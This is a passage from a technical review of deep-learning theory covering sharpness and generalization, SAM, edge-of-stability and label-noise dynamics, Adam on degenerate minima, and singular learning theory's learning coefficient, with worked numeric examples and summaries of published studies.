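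Other measures use information geometry, including one by Jang and coauthors that *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites. If such a measure defines the length of a step δ by the change in predictions, √(δᵀFδ), where F is the Fisher information matrix, it gives the same sharpness for all realizable minima of the population loss L with log loss. The Hessian at these minima equals F, so the curvature per unit of squared length is 1 in every direction that is not flat. Only the difference between the training Hessian and F could then distinguish trained networks.

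### Whether flatness predicts test performance

Studies of many trained networks disagree about how well sharpness correlates with generalization. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large 2020 comparison by Jiang and coauthors, in which sharpness-based measures correlated with generalization more highly than any others tested. In 2023, Andriushchenko and coauthors tested measures that do not change under rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that sharpness may not correlate strongly with generalization in modern architectures and settings. It proposes a new measure and reports a strong correlation for it, but *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* cites experiments in which flatness correlated negatively with generalization.

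Removing the effect of rescaling therefore does not reliably make sharpness a good predictor. Yang and colleagues suggest that sharpness predicted generalization well in earlier work because most published studies used reasonably good models and data. When they varied both, they found groups of networks with almost equal Hessian eigenvalues but different test accuracy. Networks trained on noisy labels could have small eigenvalues and generalize poorly, as in the example of the memorized passage.

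A good solution can also be sharp because the task demands it. Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that tighter decision boundaries can increase sharpness even in classifiers that generalize perfectly. A model with one parameter shows the effect. Let the input x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the probability of label 1 be

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − t))),

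where k is known and the parameter t has a true value of ½. For large k, the curvature of L at the minimum is about k and the lowest possible population loss is about 3.3/k. Raising k from 100 to 1,000 therefore makes the minimum ten times sharper while lowering the loss from 0.033 to 0.0033. A study that pooled the two tasks would find that sharper minima had lower test loss.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

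Foret and coauthors introduced sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which tries to find parameters w with a low worst-case loss nearby. It minimizes

max L_n(w + δ), with the maximum over all δ of length at most ρ.

Finding the exact maximum would be expensive, so each update uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient at w and move a distance ρ uphill along it.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point.
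3. Return to w and take an ordinary step against the second gradient.

At a minimum where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is h, the worst-case rise in loss within distance ρ is about ½hρ². For ρ = 0.1 on the hyperbola ab = 1, this is about 0.02 at a = 1 and about 1 at a = 10, so SAM's objective is lower for balanced weights. Balancing the weights cannot improve the predictions, because the function is the same everywhere on the hyperbola. If SAM improves accuracy, training must have reached a different function.

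Methods that seek flat minima have improved accuracy in image classification, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning* notes. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains SAM's tendency toward flat regions by its penalty on sharpness. But better accuracy together with lower sharpness does not prove that flatness caused the improvement. SAM changes the gradient at every step, which can affect the features the network learns and the size of its weights. Each step also needs two gradient computations, so a fair comparison should give plain SGD about twice as many steps.

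With unlimited fresh data, SAM's objective is the worst-case population loss around w instead of L(w). In the abx network with c = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this objective is lowest where a = b and ab = 0.995, so minimizing it would give a slightly higher population loss but more robustness to changes in the weights. Some studies have found only limited gains from SAM in language models that see each example once. These results would make sense if SAM helps mainly by reducing overfitting, but they do not show that flatness is the reason it helps.

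## How step size and gradient noise choose a point in a valley

Gradient descent can reach flatter minima even without SAM's extra uphill step, for two reasons. With a fixed step size, it cannot settle in a valley whose walls are too steep, and noise in the gradients can move the parameters along a valley floor even where the loss is level.

### The steepest minimum a step size allows

At displacement x from the valley floor along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue h, the slope is hx, so a gradient step of size α changes x to (1 − αh)x. If αh is between 0 and 2, x shrinks in magnitude. If αh is above 2, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the floor and lands farther up the opposite wall. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum where the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/α.

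On the hyperbola ab = 1 of the abx network, the largest eigenvalue is 2(a² + 1/a²). With a step size of 0.4, the stability limit on this eigenvalue is 5, which allows only minima with |a| between about 0.71 and 1.41. Raising the step size to 0.5 lowers the limit to 4, the smallest value the eigenvalue takes on the hyperbola.

A run that starts near a forbidden minimum does not have to diverge. Write e for the error ab − 1. One step changes a to a − 2αeb and b to b − 2αea, and therefore

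new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4α²e²) · old (a² − b²).

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but finite steps that are not too large shrink its magnitude whenever the error is nonzero. On the hyperbola, curvature is lower when a² and b² are closer, so a run that bounces between the valley's walls moves to a flatter part of the valley.

For example, a run with step size 0.4 starts at (1.5, 0.68), close to a minimum with largest eigenvalue 5.4. The error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.02 to about 0.2 in 21 steps, which raises the loss about a hundredfold. Meanwhile a² − b² falls from 1.79 to below 1.5, which brings the curvature under the limit, and the error starts to shrink. The run ends near (1.35, 0.74), where the largest eigenvalue is 4.7. A second run starts at (2, 0.51), where the curvature is much farther above the limit. Its loss climbs to 1.9 before it settles at almost exactly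 (1, 1).

### The edge of stability

In the abx network this happens once, because the floor is level. In deep networks the largest eigenvalue tends to rise as training lowers the loss, so training keeps reaching the limit. Why the eigenvalue rises remains unexplained. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this behavior in a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR10 with the squared loss, using the gradient of the full training loss L_n and a step size of 0.01. The largest eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, the loss rose, and the eigenvalue fell below 200, which damped the oscillation. Similar cycles continued for the rest of training, while the loss fell over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

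The individual oscillations are hard to predict, but their average effect is simpler:

1. Write the parameters as w̄ + xu, where w̄ is their average position over many steps, u the top eigenvector and x the oscillating displacement.
2. The gradient at that point is about ∇L_n(w̄) + xhu + ½x²∇h, where h is now the largest eigenvalue as a function of the parameters.
3. Over many steps x averages to zero, so the second term cancels. The average of x² is some positive number V, so the third term remains and pushes towards lower curvature.
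4. The average position therefore moves against ∇L_n + ½V∇h.
5. Only one value of V holds h exactly at the limit, V = −2(∇h·∇L_n)/‖∇h‖².

With this V, the path follows the downhill direction minus the component that would raise h, so it moves along the boundary of the region where h is at most 2/α. Cohen and colleagues call this path a central flow and extend it to the case where several eigenvalues are at the limit by replacing V with a covariance matrix.

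They tested the flow by computing it alongside gradient descent. For the vision transformer, the flow stayed close to gradient descent, while ordinary gradient flow moved steadily away. When three eigenvalues had reached the limit, the flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each of the three directions. It also predicted the average training loss, which exceeds the loss on the central path by the total variance of the oscillations divided by α. Other architectures gave similar results. The match gets worse at large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss, which seem more common with cross-entropy. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training.

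The step size thus sets both the speed of training and the region in which training can stay. On a level floor, however, ∇L_n is zero, so V is zero and the central flow does not move. The stability limit excludes the ends of the hyperbola ab = 1 but does not distinguish among the remaining minima.

### Label noise and the drift along the floor

Label noise makes SGD drift toward the points in the valley where a² = b². If the abx network's inputs x are +1 or −1, and each label is x plus fresh noise ν with mean 0 and variance σ², an SGD step on one example has the same form as before, with e − νx in place of e. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4α²(e − νx)², which for small steps averages about 1 − 4α²σ².

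With α = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the difference between a² and b² halves about every 1,700 steps. The run moves along the valley floor to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the flattest points on the hyperbola, although the stability limit of 200 allows minima fifty times as sharp. Halving the step size makes the drift take four times as many steps.

The same reasoning works for larger networks, in outline:

1. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement x by 1 − αh and adds noise of variance α²C, where C is the variance of the gradient noise. For small steps, the variance of x settles at αC/(2h).
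2. With the squared loss, the gradient on one example at an otherwise perfect fit is −2ν∇f. Its variance in this direction is 2σ²h, so the variance of x is ασ² in every curved direction.
3. As in the central flow, this variance adds a curvature term to the average gradient, here ½ασ² times the gradient of the trace of the Hessian. The parameters drift along the floor towards a lower trace.

Larger batches slow the drift, because averaging over m examples divides C by m. Cohen and colleagues credit Blanc and coauthors with the first argument of this type for SGD, in 2019. Damian, Ma and Lee, and later Li, Wang and Arora, developed it further. According to Cohen and colleagues, these analyses hold only in limiting cases, such as vanishing step sizes, and only once the loss is near zero. Whether a lower trace improves predictions is a separate question, covered in the previous section.

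### Where the noise stops and where it continues

The drift needs gradient noise, which vanishes when the network fits the training set exactly. The gradient on each example is ℓ′∇f, and under the squared loss an exact fit makes ℓ′ zero on every example. Every batch gradient is then zero, so SGD stops moving. This also holds for noisy labels if the network has memorized them. A network too small to memorize its labels still has errors on individual examples when the gradient of L_n is zero, so batch gradients keep moving it.

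In one-pass training on inherently random data, the gradient is noisy even at the population minimum. For the earlier passage with two equally likely continuations, the derivative of the log loss with respect to the output z at that minimum is −½ for one continuation and +½ for the other. The gradient's variance is therefore ¼, which equals the curvature, as the Fisher identity requires.

When a network has instead memorized one continuation and gives it a probability p of 0.99, the squared gradient on that example is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the curvature. The drift is then very slow, but it has not stopped, because no finite weights bring the cross-entropy gradient to zero.

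### How noise grows with curvature

The size of the noise in each direction determines which curvatures the drift reduces most. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) measured this noise in small image classifiers after training. In one fully connected layer of each network, they compared the noise variance C with the curvature h along the leading Hessian eigenvectors and fitted C ∝ h^γ. The table gives the range of γ over tasks with 3, 6 and 10 classes.

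| Images and network | γ with squared error | γ with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96 to 1.07 | 1.14 to 1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1.31 to 1.38 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 1.00 to 1.12 | 1.27 to 1.51 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 1.00 to 1.04 | 1.08 to 1.10 |

With squared error, noise is roughly proportional to curvature, as in the label-noise calculation. With cross-entropy, noise grows faster than in proportion to curvature. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference through the Hessians of single examples. The curvature of L_n is the average of these Hessians, and they derive that the noise covariance is roughly proportional to the average of the squared Hessians. The memorized passage is the extreme case. When p is close to 1, the curvature is about 1 − p and the squared gradient is (1 − p)², so noise scales with curvature to the power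 2.

They also prove that γ must lie between 1 and 2 if no single-example Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A few of the squared-error fits fall slightly below 1, so the assumptions hold only approximately. In another test, they gave all the most sharply curved examples the same top eigenvalue. This hardly changed the exponent for networks trained with squared error, but lowered it towards 1 for those trained with cross-entropy. So with cross-entropy, the examples with the most curvature are also the best aligned with the steep directions of the whole loss.

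An exponent γ above 1 changes the drift because the variance of the displacement, αC/(2h), then grows with curvature, in proportion to h^(γ−1). For γ = 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 10 times the variance. The noise therefore acts more strongly against the largest eigenvalues than a penalty on the trace would.

A single power law no longer fitted when the analysis combined several layers. The measurements also come from networks that reused at most 50,000 images until they fitted nearly all of them, so the results do not carry over directly to one-pass training. Zhang and colleagues reject strict proportionality partly because each training image has one fixed label, which a network with finite weights never predicts with certainty. Fresh text has truly random continuations, and to the extent that a language model has learned their probabilities, the Fisher identity predicts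 an exponent of 1.

### River valleys in language-model pretraining

The valleys discussed so far have level or nearly level floors, but during pretraining the floor slopes. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this slope to explain the unusual loss curve of warmup-stable-decay schedules. In these schedules, the step size (or learning rate) rises briefly, stays high for most of the run and drops quickly at the end. The loss stays above that of other schedules during the long middle phase, then falls sharply during the decay and often ends lower.

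In Wen and colleagues' explanation, the loss landscape is a valley with a river at the bottom. The river is a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian, and all other directions are much steeper. The loss is the height of the river plus the extra height from the parameters bouncing between the walls. In one direction of steepness h, the extra height averages ½h · αC/(2h) = αC/4. The steepness cancels because steeper walls hold the parameters closer to the river. For a straight river, they prove that the extra loss is proportional to the step size and that progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the step sizes so far.

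In the loss ½x² − 0.03y, the river runs along y. With step size α and noise of variance 4 in the x gradient, the noise raises the loss by about α on average, while movement along the river lowers it by 0.0009α per step.

| Steps taken | Average loss with α = 0.1 | Average loss with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | −0.80 | −0.08 |

After 500 steps the small step size looks better, although the run with the large step size is ten times farther down the river. If that run switches to a step size of 0.01 after 10,000 steps, its loss falls by another 0.09 within a few hundred steps. The same fall would take 1,000 steps at the large step size.

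Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They saved its weights after 20 and 25 billion tokens of training at a constant step size, then measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, as expected if the ends lie on opposite walls. When they instead let the step size decay over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line from the starting weights to the final ones. Both results fit the river picture, but they would also occur in an ordinary bowl, where the average of two noisy positions is closer to the bottom than either one.

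A more specific prediction is that the decay mainly helps with uncertain tokens. In a toy language of cities and their residents' names, Wen and colleagues show that, at the minimum, the trace of the Hessian of the population loss for one city is 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. The trace is 0.5 for two equally common names but only 0.02 if one name has a probability of 99%. Uncertain tokens therefore create the steep walls and the noise that never vanishes, while nearly certain tokens create the flat directions, where progress is slow.

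To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about such cities, once with a constant step size and once with a decaying one. The decay lowered the loss more for cities whose names were more uncertain (rank correlation 0.39). For cities whose names were nearly certain, the decaying step size did slightly worse than the constant one.

The picture also led to a new schedule. If the decay phase makes progress along the river too, a developer who wants to train further doesn't need to go back to the weights from before the decay. Wen and colleagues therefore raised the step size again right after each decay, in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. One run gave usable models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, with validation losses at most 0.006 above those of separate runs with a cosine schedule planned for each length. Repeating the cosine schedule within one run gave a loss 0.04 higher,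 in a test with 0.6 billion parameters. Varying the length of the decay between 8% and 12% of the run made little difference, but starting it just after a loss spike raised the loss by about 0.02.

These tests support the division of the loss into two parts better than they support a single river. The theory requires every direction but one to be more than four times as steep as the flattest. Meterez and colleagues (2026) measured a language-model spectrum that decays smoothly over a wide range, which makes such a gap unlikely, and Wen and colleagues suggest extending the river to several dimensions. Meterez and colleagues also found that the quadratic approximation is accurate late in training, which supports the division into two parts. The theorem for SGD also assumes that the walls hardly change along the river, so it leaves out the drift towards flatter regions.

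### Adam where the walls are flatter than quadratic

People usually train language models with Adam or a relative of it rather than plain SGD. Around some minima, the loss has no quadratic term in certain directions. For instance, it can grow as the fourth power of the distance around minima with duplicated units. Gradient descent is very slow there because the slope shrinks quickly near the minimum. On the loss ¼x⁴ with a step size of 0.1, it needs about 50,000 steps to go from x = 1 to 0.01, and about 5 million to reach 0.001. The number of steps grows as the inverse square of the final distance, with or without momentum.

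Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves each parameter by αm/√v. At each step, m keeps a fraction β₁ of its old value and v keeps a fraction β₂. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, prove that near the minimum of x^k, for even k of at least 4, each step eventually multiplies x by

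β₂^(1/(2(k − 2))).

For k = 4 and β₂ = 0.99, x falls tenfold about every 920 steps, however small it already is. This happens because v can shrink by at most 1% per step, while the squared gradient shrinks faster. As v decays at this steady rate, the effective step size α/√v grows exponentially, which offsets the vanishing curvature.

On a quadratic loss, the curvature stays constant, so the same growth in step size eventually crosses the stability limit and the loss spikes. Even on ¼x⁴, stability requires β₁ to be less than β₂, along with a minor second condition. With β₁ = 0.9, Bai and colleagues saw steady convergence for β₂ = 0.91, convergence interrupted by spikes for 0.895, and constant oscillation for 0.8. In preliminary experiments, transformers had more Hessian eigenvalues near zero than convolutional networks, and Adam's advantage over gradient descent was larger on transformers.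 That fits the theory, but the two kinds of network differ in many other ways.

Adam's oscillations can also affect where a run ends. Cohen and colleagues derive a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients. They find that RMSProp moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

The convergence theorem covers one parameter and exact gradients, and noise changes the outcome. On the line a = b = s through the crossing in the abx network with c = 0, the average gradient in each weight is 2s³, but the noise from random labels is proportional to s. Near the crossing, the noise therefore dominates v, and Adam takes random steps of roughly size α, no matter how small s is. Bai and colleagues cite a proof that adaptive methods with random gradients cannot converge unless the step size shrinks. Their exponential convergence result therefore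 applies to exact fits of a training set, where the noise vanishes, while one-pass pretraining on text still needs the step size to decay.

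## The volume of low-loss regions and the learning coefficient

An alternative to following an optimizer step by step is to measure the volume of each low-loss region in parameter space. A procedure that picks low-loss parameters more or less at random will mostly pick from the largest regions. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, makes this idea precise. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, is a property of the population loss L.

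### How fast the volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings whose population loss is at most ε above the minimum. For small ε, and under conditions that come later,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here C is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε falls, so parameters with very low loss are plentiful.

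With one parameter w between −1 and 1, the loss w² is at most ε when |w| ≤ √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so the learning coefficient λ, which is the exponent of ε, is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

The table gives three more losses on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. Both weights affect a² + b², but only a affects a². The third loss, a²b², is that of the abx network with c = 0, and its minima form two crossing lines. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses w² and a²b² to introduce the theory.

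| Loss | λ | m | Volume for ε = 0.0001 | Volume for ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| a² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

For a²b², the exact low-loss area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm arises because the low-loss strip along each line widens towards the crossing. At a distance a from the crossing, the strip is about 2√ε/a wide, so each tenfold reduction in distance adds the same area. As ε falls, more of these tenfold reductions fit in before the strip is as wide as its distance from the crossing. The low-loss area therefore slowly concentrates around the crossing. The central square where |a| and |b| are at most 0.1 is 1% of the whole square, but it contains 18% of the low-loss area for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 55% for ε = 10⁻⁸.

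A volume estimate based on the Hessian treats the low-loss region as an ellipse with area 2πε/√(det H), where det H is the product of the Hessian's two eigenvalues. This gives the correct area, πε, for a² + b². But for a², and for a²b² at the crossing, the determinant is zero, so the estimate is infinite in both cases.

A common way to handle zero eigenvalues is to add a small number to every eigenvalue, but *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an essay on singular learning theory, warns against this. For a², adding 0.001 gives an area of 0.014 when ε = 0.0001, about a third of the true value. When ε = 0.000001, it gives 0.00014, less than a twenty-fifth of the true value, because the estimate still shrinks in proportion to ε instead of √ε. Leaving out the zero eigenvalues works for a², but not for w⁴ or the crossing, whose eigenvalues are all zero.

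### Effective parameters

In the simplest singular-free case, the excess loss near a minimum is a sum of terms cᵢwᵢ² over d′ of the d parameters, and the others have no effect. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That’s Good*, show that the volume is then proportional to

ε^(d′/2) / √(c₁ ⋯ c_d′).

So λ is d′/2, half the number of directions that change the predictions, and the curvatures affect only the constant. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which each curved direction added 1/(2n) to the population loss, however steep it was. Murfet and colleagues therefore interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters. It need not be a whole number, because a direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power, as it does when duplicated units move apart, adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

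The target matters as well as the network. Consider a network with ten inputs and 11 parameters,

f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀).

- Half the parameter count is 5.5, the value λ would have if every direction were curved.
- If the target is a nonzero linear function, the ten products abᵢ must each take the right value, and λ = 5.
- If the target is always zero, setting a = 0 is enough, whatever the other ten weights are, and λ = 1/2.

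The same architecture thus has a tenth as many effective parameters for the simpler target. In experiments with small networks, Murfet and colleagues also found that λ was lower for simpler targets.

### From the population loss to a finite sample

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, which does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over the parameters, and after n examples it gives each setting a weight proportional to

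φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)),

where L_n is the average log loss. These weights form the posterior. The Bayesian free energy F_n is the negative logarithm of their total, and equals the negative log probability that the model as a whole gives to the data. Watanabe proved that for large n

F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where w* is a minimum of L, and the omitted random term stays bounded as n grows. In ordinary statistical models, where the minimum is a single point with positive curvature in every direction, λ is d/2 and m is 1. The formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing models, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out.

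A rough derivation shows where the volume comes in:

1. A setting with an excess loss of ε has its weight multiplied by about e^(−nε). Settings within about 1/n of the minimum keep most of their weight, and the rest soon lose theirs.
2. The total weight is therefore about exp(−nL_n(w*)) · V(1/n).
3. Since V(1/n) is about C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), the negative logarithm gives the formula.

The first step uses the excess in L, although the posterior contains L_n. This substitution works if the sampling noise is small wherever the excess is small. Let K be the excess population loss of w, and suppose the difference in loss between w and w* on one example has variance at most a constant times K. Summed over n examples, this difference has mean nK and standard deviation of order √(nK). For K = 1/n, both are of order 1, however large n is. For K = 100/n, the mean is 100 and the noise is only about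 10. Sampling noise therefore changes the bounded term in F_n but does not change λ.

In the example from the section on finite samples, 100 noisy labels split the crossed lines into two branches, but the barrier between them was only 0.01, which is 1/n. The posterior covers loss differences of that size, so it still includes both branches and the crossing between them. The exponent of L describes the posterior well, even though the minima of L_n have a different shape.

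Levine lists the assumptions behind the theorem. The parameters lie in a bounded region where the prior is positive, the excess loss is analytic (a power series describes it near every point), and the variance condition above holds. ReLU networks can violate analyticity. The variance condition can fail when the target is not realizable, because two different functions may then have the same lowest population loss. Their total training losses differ by an amount of order √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. If the difference on one example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total difference is typically about 10 after 10,000 examples and 1,000 after 100 million. A difference of 10 in λ contributes 92 and 184 at those sizes. With enough data, random variation in the sample, rather than λ, would therefore determine which of the two functions is favored.

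The expansion also holds for some unrealizable targets, and *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) includes them in its version. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* accepts that real data are never exactly realizable, and says the theory is "in novel territory" outside one well-behaved class of models.

### The price of λ/n

The free energy also gives the expected loss on new data. By the chain rule of probability, F_n is the running total of the log losses that the posterior incurs when it predicts each example from the earlier ones. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the average increase from F_n to F_{n+1}. Its excess over the minimum is about

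λ[log(n + 1) − log n] ≈ λ/n.

Watanabe proved this for realizable targets. In the 11-parameter network with 1,000 examples, the excess is about 0.005 for a nonzero target and 0.0005 for the zero target.

These figures are for predictions averaged over the whole posterior. A single best-fitting setting also has an excess proportional to 1/n, but Murfet and colleagues note that the constant is generally larger than λ in singular models. For example, suppose the 11-parameter network has a target of zero, independent inputs with variance 1, and labels with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best fit includes a spurious correlation with each of the ten inputs, and each adds 1/(2n) to the excess, for a total of 5/n. This is ten times the Bayesian value of 0.5/n. The posterior average has a smaller excess because most of the posterior's volume lies near a = 0, where the output is close to zero.

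Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, so a small λ implies a low population loss only if that setting is typical of the posterior.

### Choosing between two solutions

We can also use the free energy to compare regions of the same network's parameter space. Restricting the integral to a neighbourhood of one solution gives the same expansion, with that neighbourhood's own λ. If two regions have equal population loss, the posterior weight shifts towards the one with the smaller λ as the number of examples n grows. A difference of 1 in λ multiplies the odds in favour of that region by n.

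When the losses differ, the two terms compete. Suppose solution A has a population loss 0.001 lower than solution B, but its λ is higher by 10. A has the lower free energy when

0.001 · n > 10 log n,

which holds beyond about 117,000 examples.

| Examples | A's advantage from lower loss | B's advantage from smaller λ | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | 10³⁵ to 1 for B |
| 110,000 | 110 | 116 | 400 to 1 for B |
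| 125,000 | 125 | 117 | 2,000 to 1 for A |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | 10³⁷⁴ to 1 for A |

The table leaves out the bounded terms, which include the constants in the volume law. A difference of 10 between these constants would move the crossover by about 11,000 examples. Sampling noise also moves it. If A matches the true distribution exactly, the total difference in training loss at 117,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 15, enough to shift the crossover by about 17,000 examples in either direction.

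Still, for any one sample the switch is abrupt, with the posterior moving from almost entirely B to almost entirely A while the dataset grows by about a tenth. Singular learning theorists call this a phase transition. A Bayesian learner therefore doesn't always put most of its weight near the lowest point of L. With 10,000 examples, the posterior concentrates around the slightly worse solution B because the region there is much larger at the relevant scale.

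That scale is a weak point when the theory is applied to large networks. A language model may train on 10¹² tokens, but nobody trains one to within 10⁻¹² of the minimum loss. At a larger ε the effective exponent can be different. For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², the volume scales with exponent 1/4 when ε is well above 10⁻⁸, and with exponent 1/2 only below that. So the λ of the theorem describes a limit that training may never approach. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that a few trillion tokens are far closer to infinity than to zero. That addresses the size of n, but not how far above the minimum loss training stops.

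### SGD does not sample from the posterior

The main objection is that networks learn by SGD, which is not Bayesian sampling. The same essay argues for the theory but calls this gap its author's "overall biggest source of doubt". Levine lists the connection between SGD and Bayesian sampling as an open problem.

One of several difficulties in using volume to predict where training ends is that a small low-loss region can be reached from a large set of starting points. For example, a one-dimensional loss on an interval might have two equally low minima, a sharp one with curvature 100 and a flat one with curvature 1. If gradient flow leads to the sharp minimum from 80% of the interval and to the flat one from the rest, a run from a uniformly random start finds the sharp minimum 80% of the time. But the posterior for a large sample gives the flat minimum ten times as much weight, because the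 width of each low-loss region is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to each training step, scaled so that the run eventually samples from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, accept that this works in principle but consider the time it needs unrealistic. By the Eyring–Kramers law, crossing a barrier of height 0.01 in L_n with 50,000 examples would take time of order e^500.

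SGD's noise does not spread the parameters the way the posterior does. With the squared loss and label noise, SGD's displacements have the same variance in every curved direction, while the posterior's variance in each direction is inversely proportional to the curvature. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that SGD fails to be Bayesian at small scales. On the hyperbola ab = 1 of the abx network, a posterior with a uniform prior gives a stretch around (2, ½) about 69% of the weight of an equally long stretch around (1, 1). SGD with label noise instead drifts to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and stays nearby.

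One reply is that every point on the hyperbola computes the same function, so where SGD ends up within such a region cannot affect the predictions. It would then be enough for SGD to choose between regions in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose call this the basin volume hypothesis and find it more realistic than the claim that SGD samples from the posterior, which they consider likely false. But SGD and the posterior differ in the example with two minima, where the choice is between regions. Experiments are needed to determine whether they agree in real networks.

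*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020) measured how often training produces each function, rather than each set of parameters. It trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from random starts, stopping each at the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, and counted two networks as the same function if they predicted the same labels on a test set. It compared the resulting frequencies with estimates of the functions' Bayesian probabilities and concluded that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Bayesian estimates rely on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

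As a theoretical reply, Levine also mentions that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian learning rule. But this does not show that SGD ends in each region with the probability the posterior assigns to it. Levine proposes to study the question first in deep linear networks, where the training path has an exact solution. Even there the definition needs work, because training pauses near saddles. Some directions from a saddle lead to lower loss, so the volume of points at or below its loss does not shrink to zero.

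### Networks drawn at random

A bolder claim is that volume alone explains generalization and the optimizer adds little. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this claim with guess-and-check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, checked whether the network classified all the training examples correctly, and repeated this until a network did. This procedure uses no gradients, so any preference for solutions that generalize must come from the architecture.

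The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and it had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images after seeing 2 to 32 examples. Bad solutions existed, since the network could also fit the training examples while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Yet the random networks did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by SGD with a similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues explained this by proposing that good solutions fill far more of the parameter space than bad ones, which they called the volume hypothesis.

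Chiang and colleagues compared only networks whose training losses, computed after normalizing the weights, fell in the same range. They normalized the weights because multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a constant changes the loss without changing the predicted classes. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better if the comparison weren't restricted to similar losses, because most random networks have a higher loss.

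Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the agreement to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from the same uniform distribution between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and SGD almost stops, often close to the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein compared these starting weights with the usual smaller ones, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method.

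| Method | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random networks that fit the training images | 82.8 |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3 |

Rescaling the weights of the random networks does not change their classifications, so it cannot improve their accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%, so the architecture alone removes roughly two-thirds of the errors. Properly initialized SGD removes almost four-fifths of the remaining errors. Both effects are large, so the experiment contradicts the claim that the optimizer is a minor factor.

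Peleg and Hein also found that greater width improved networks trained by SGD but hardly affected random ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth hurt both to a similar degree, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider random networks did better, but Peleg and Hein argue that that study's normalization is misleading when comparing networks of different widths, and they base their conclusions on plain test accuracy.

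The experiment is not a direct test of Watanabe's theory. Guess-and-check gives equal weight to all networks that fit the labels, whereas a posterior based on the log loss gives more weight to those with lower loss. This changes little with 16 examples, since a difference of 0.1 in L_n alters the weight by a factor of 5. The formula λ/n also describes averaged predictions for large n, whereas the table gives the average accuracy of single networks trained on 16 images. Nobody can run guess-and-check on much larger sets, because if each example were a coin toss, fitting 32 would take about 4 billion guesses and fitting 100 about 10³⁰.

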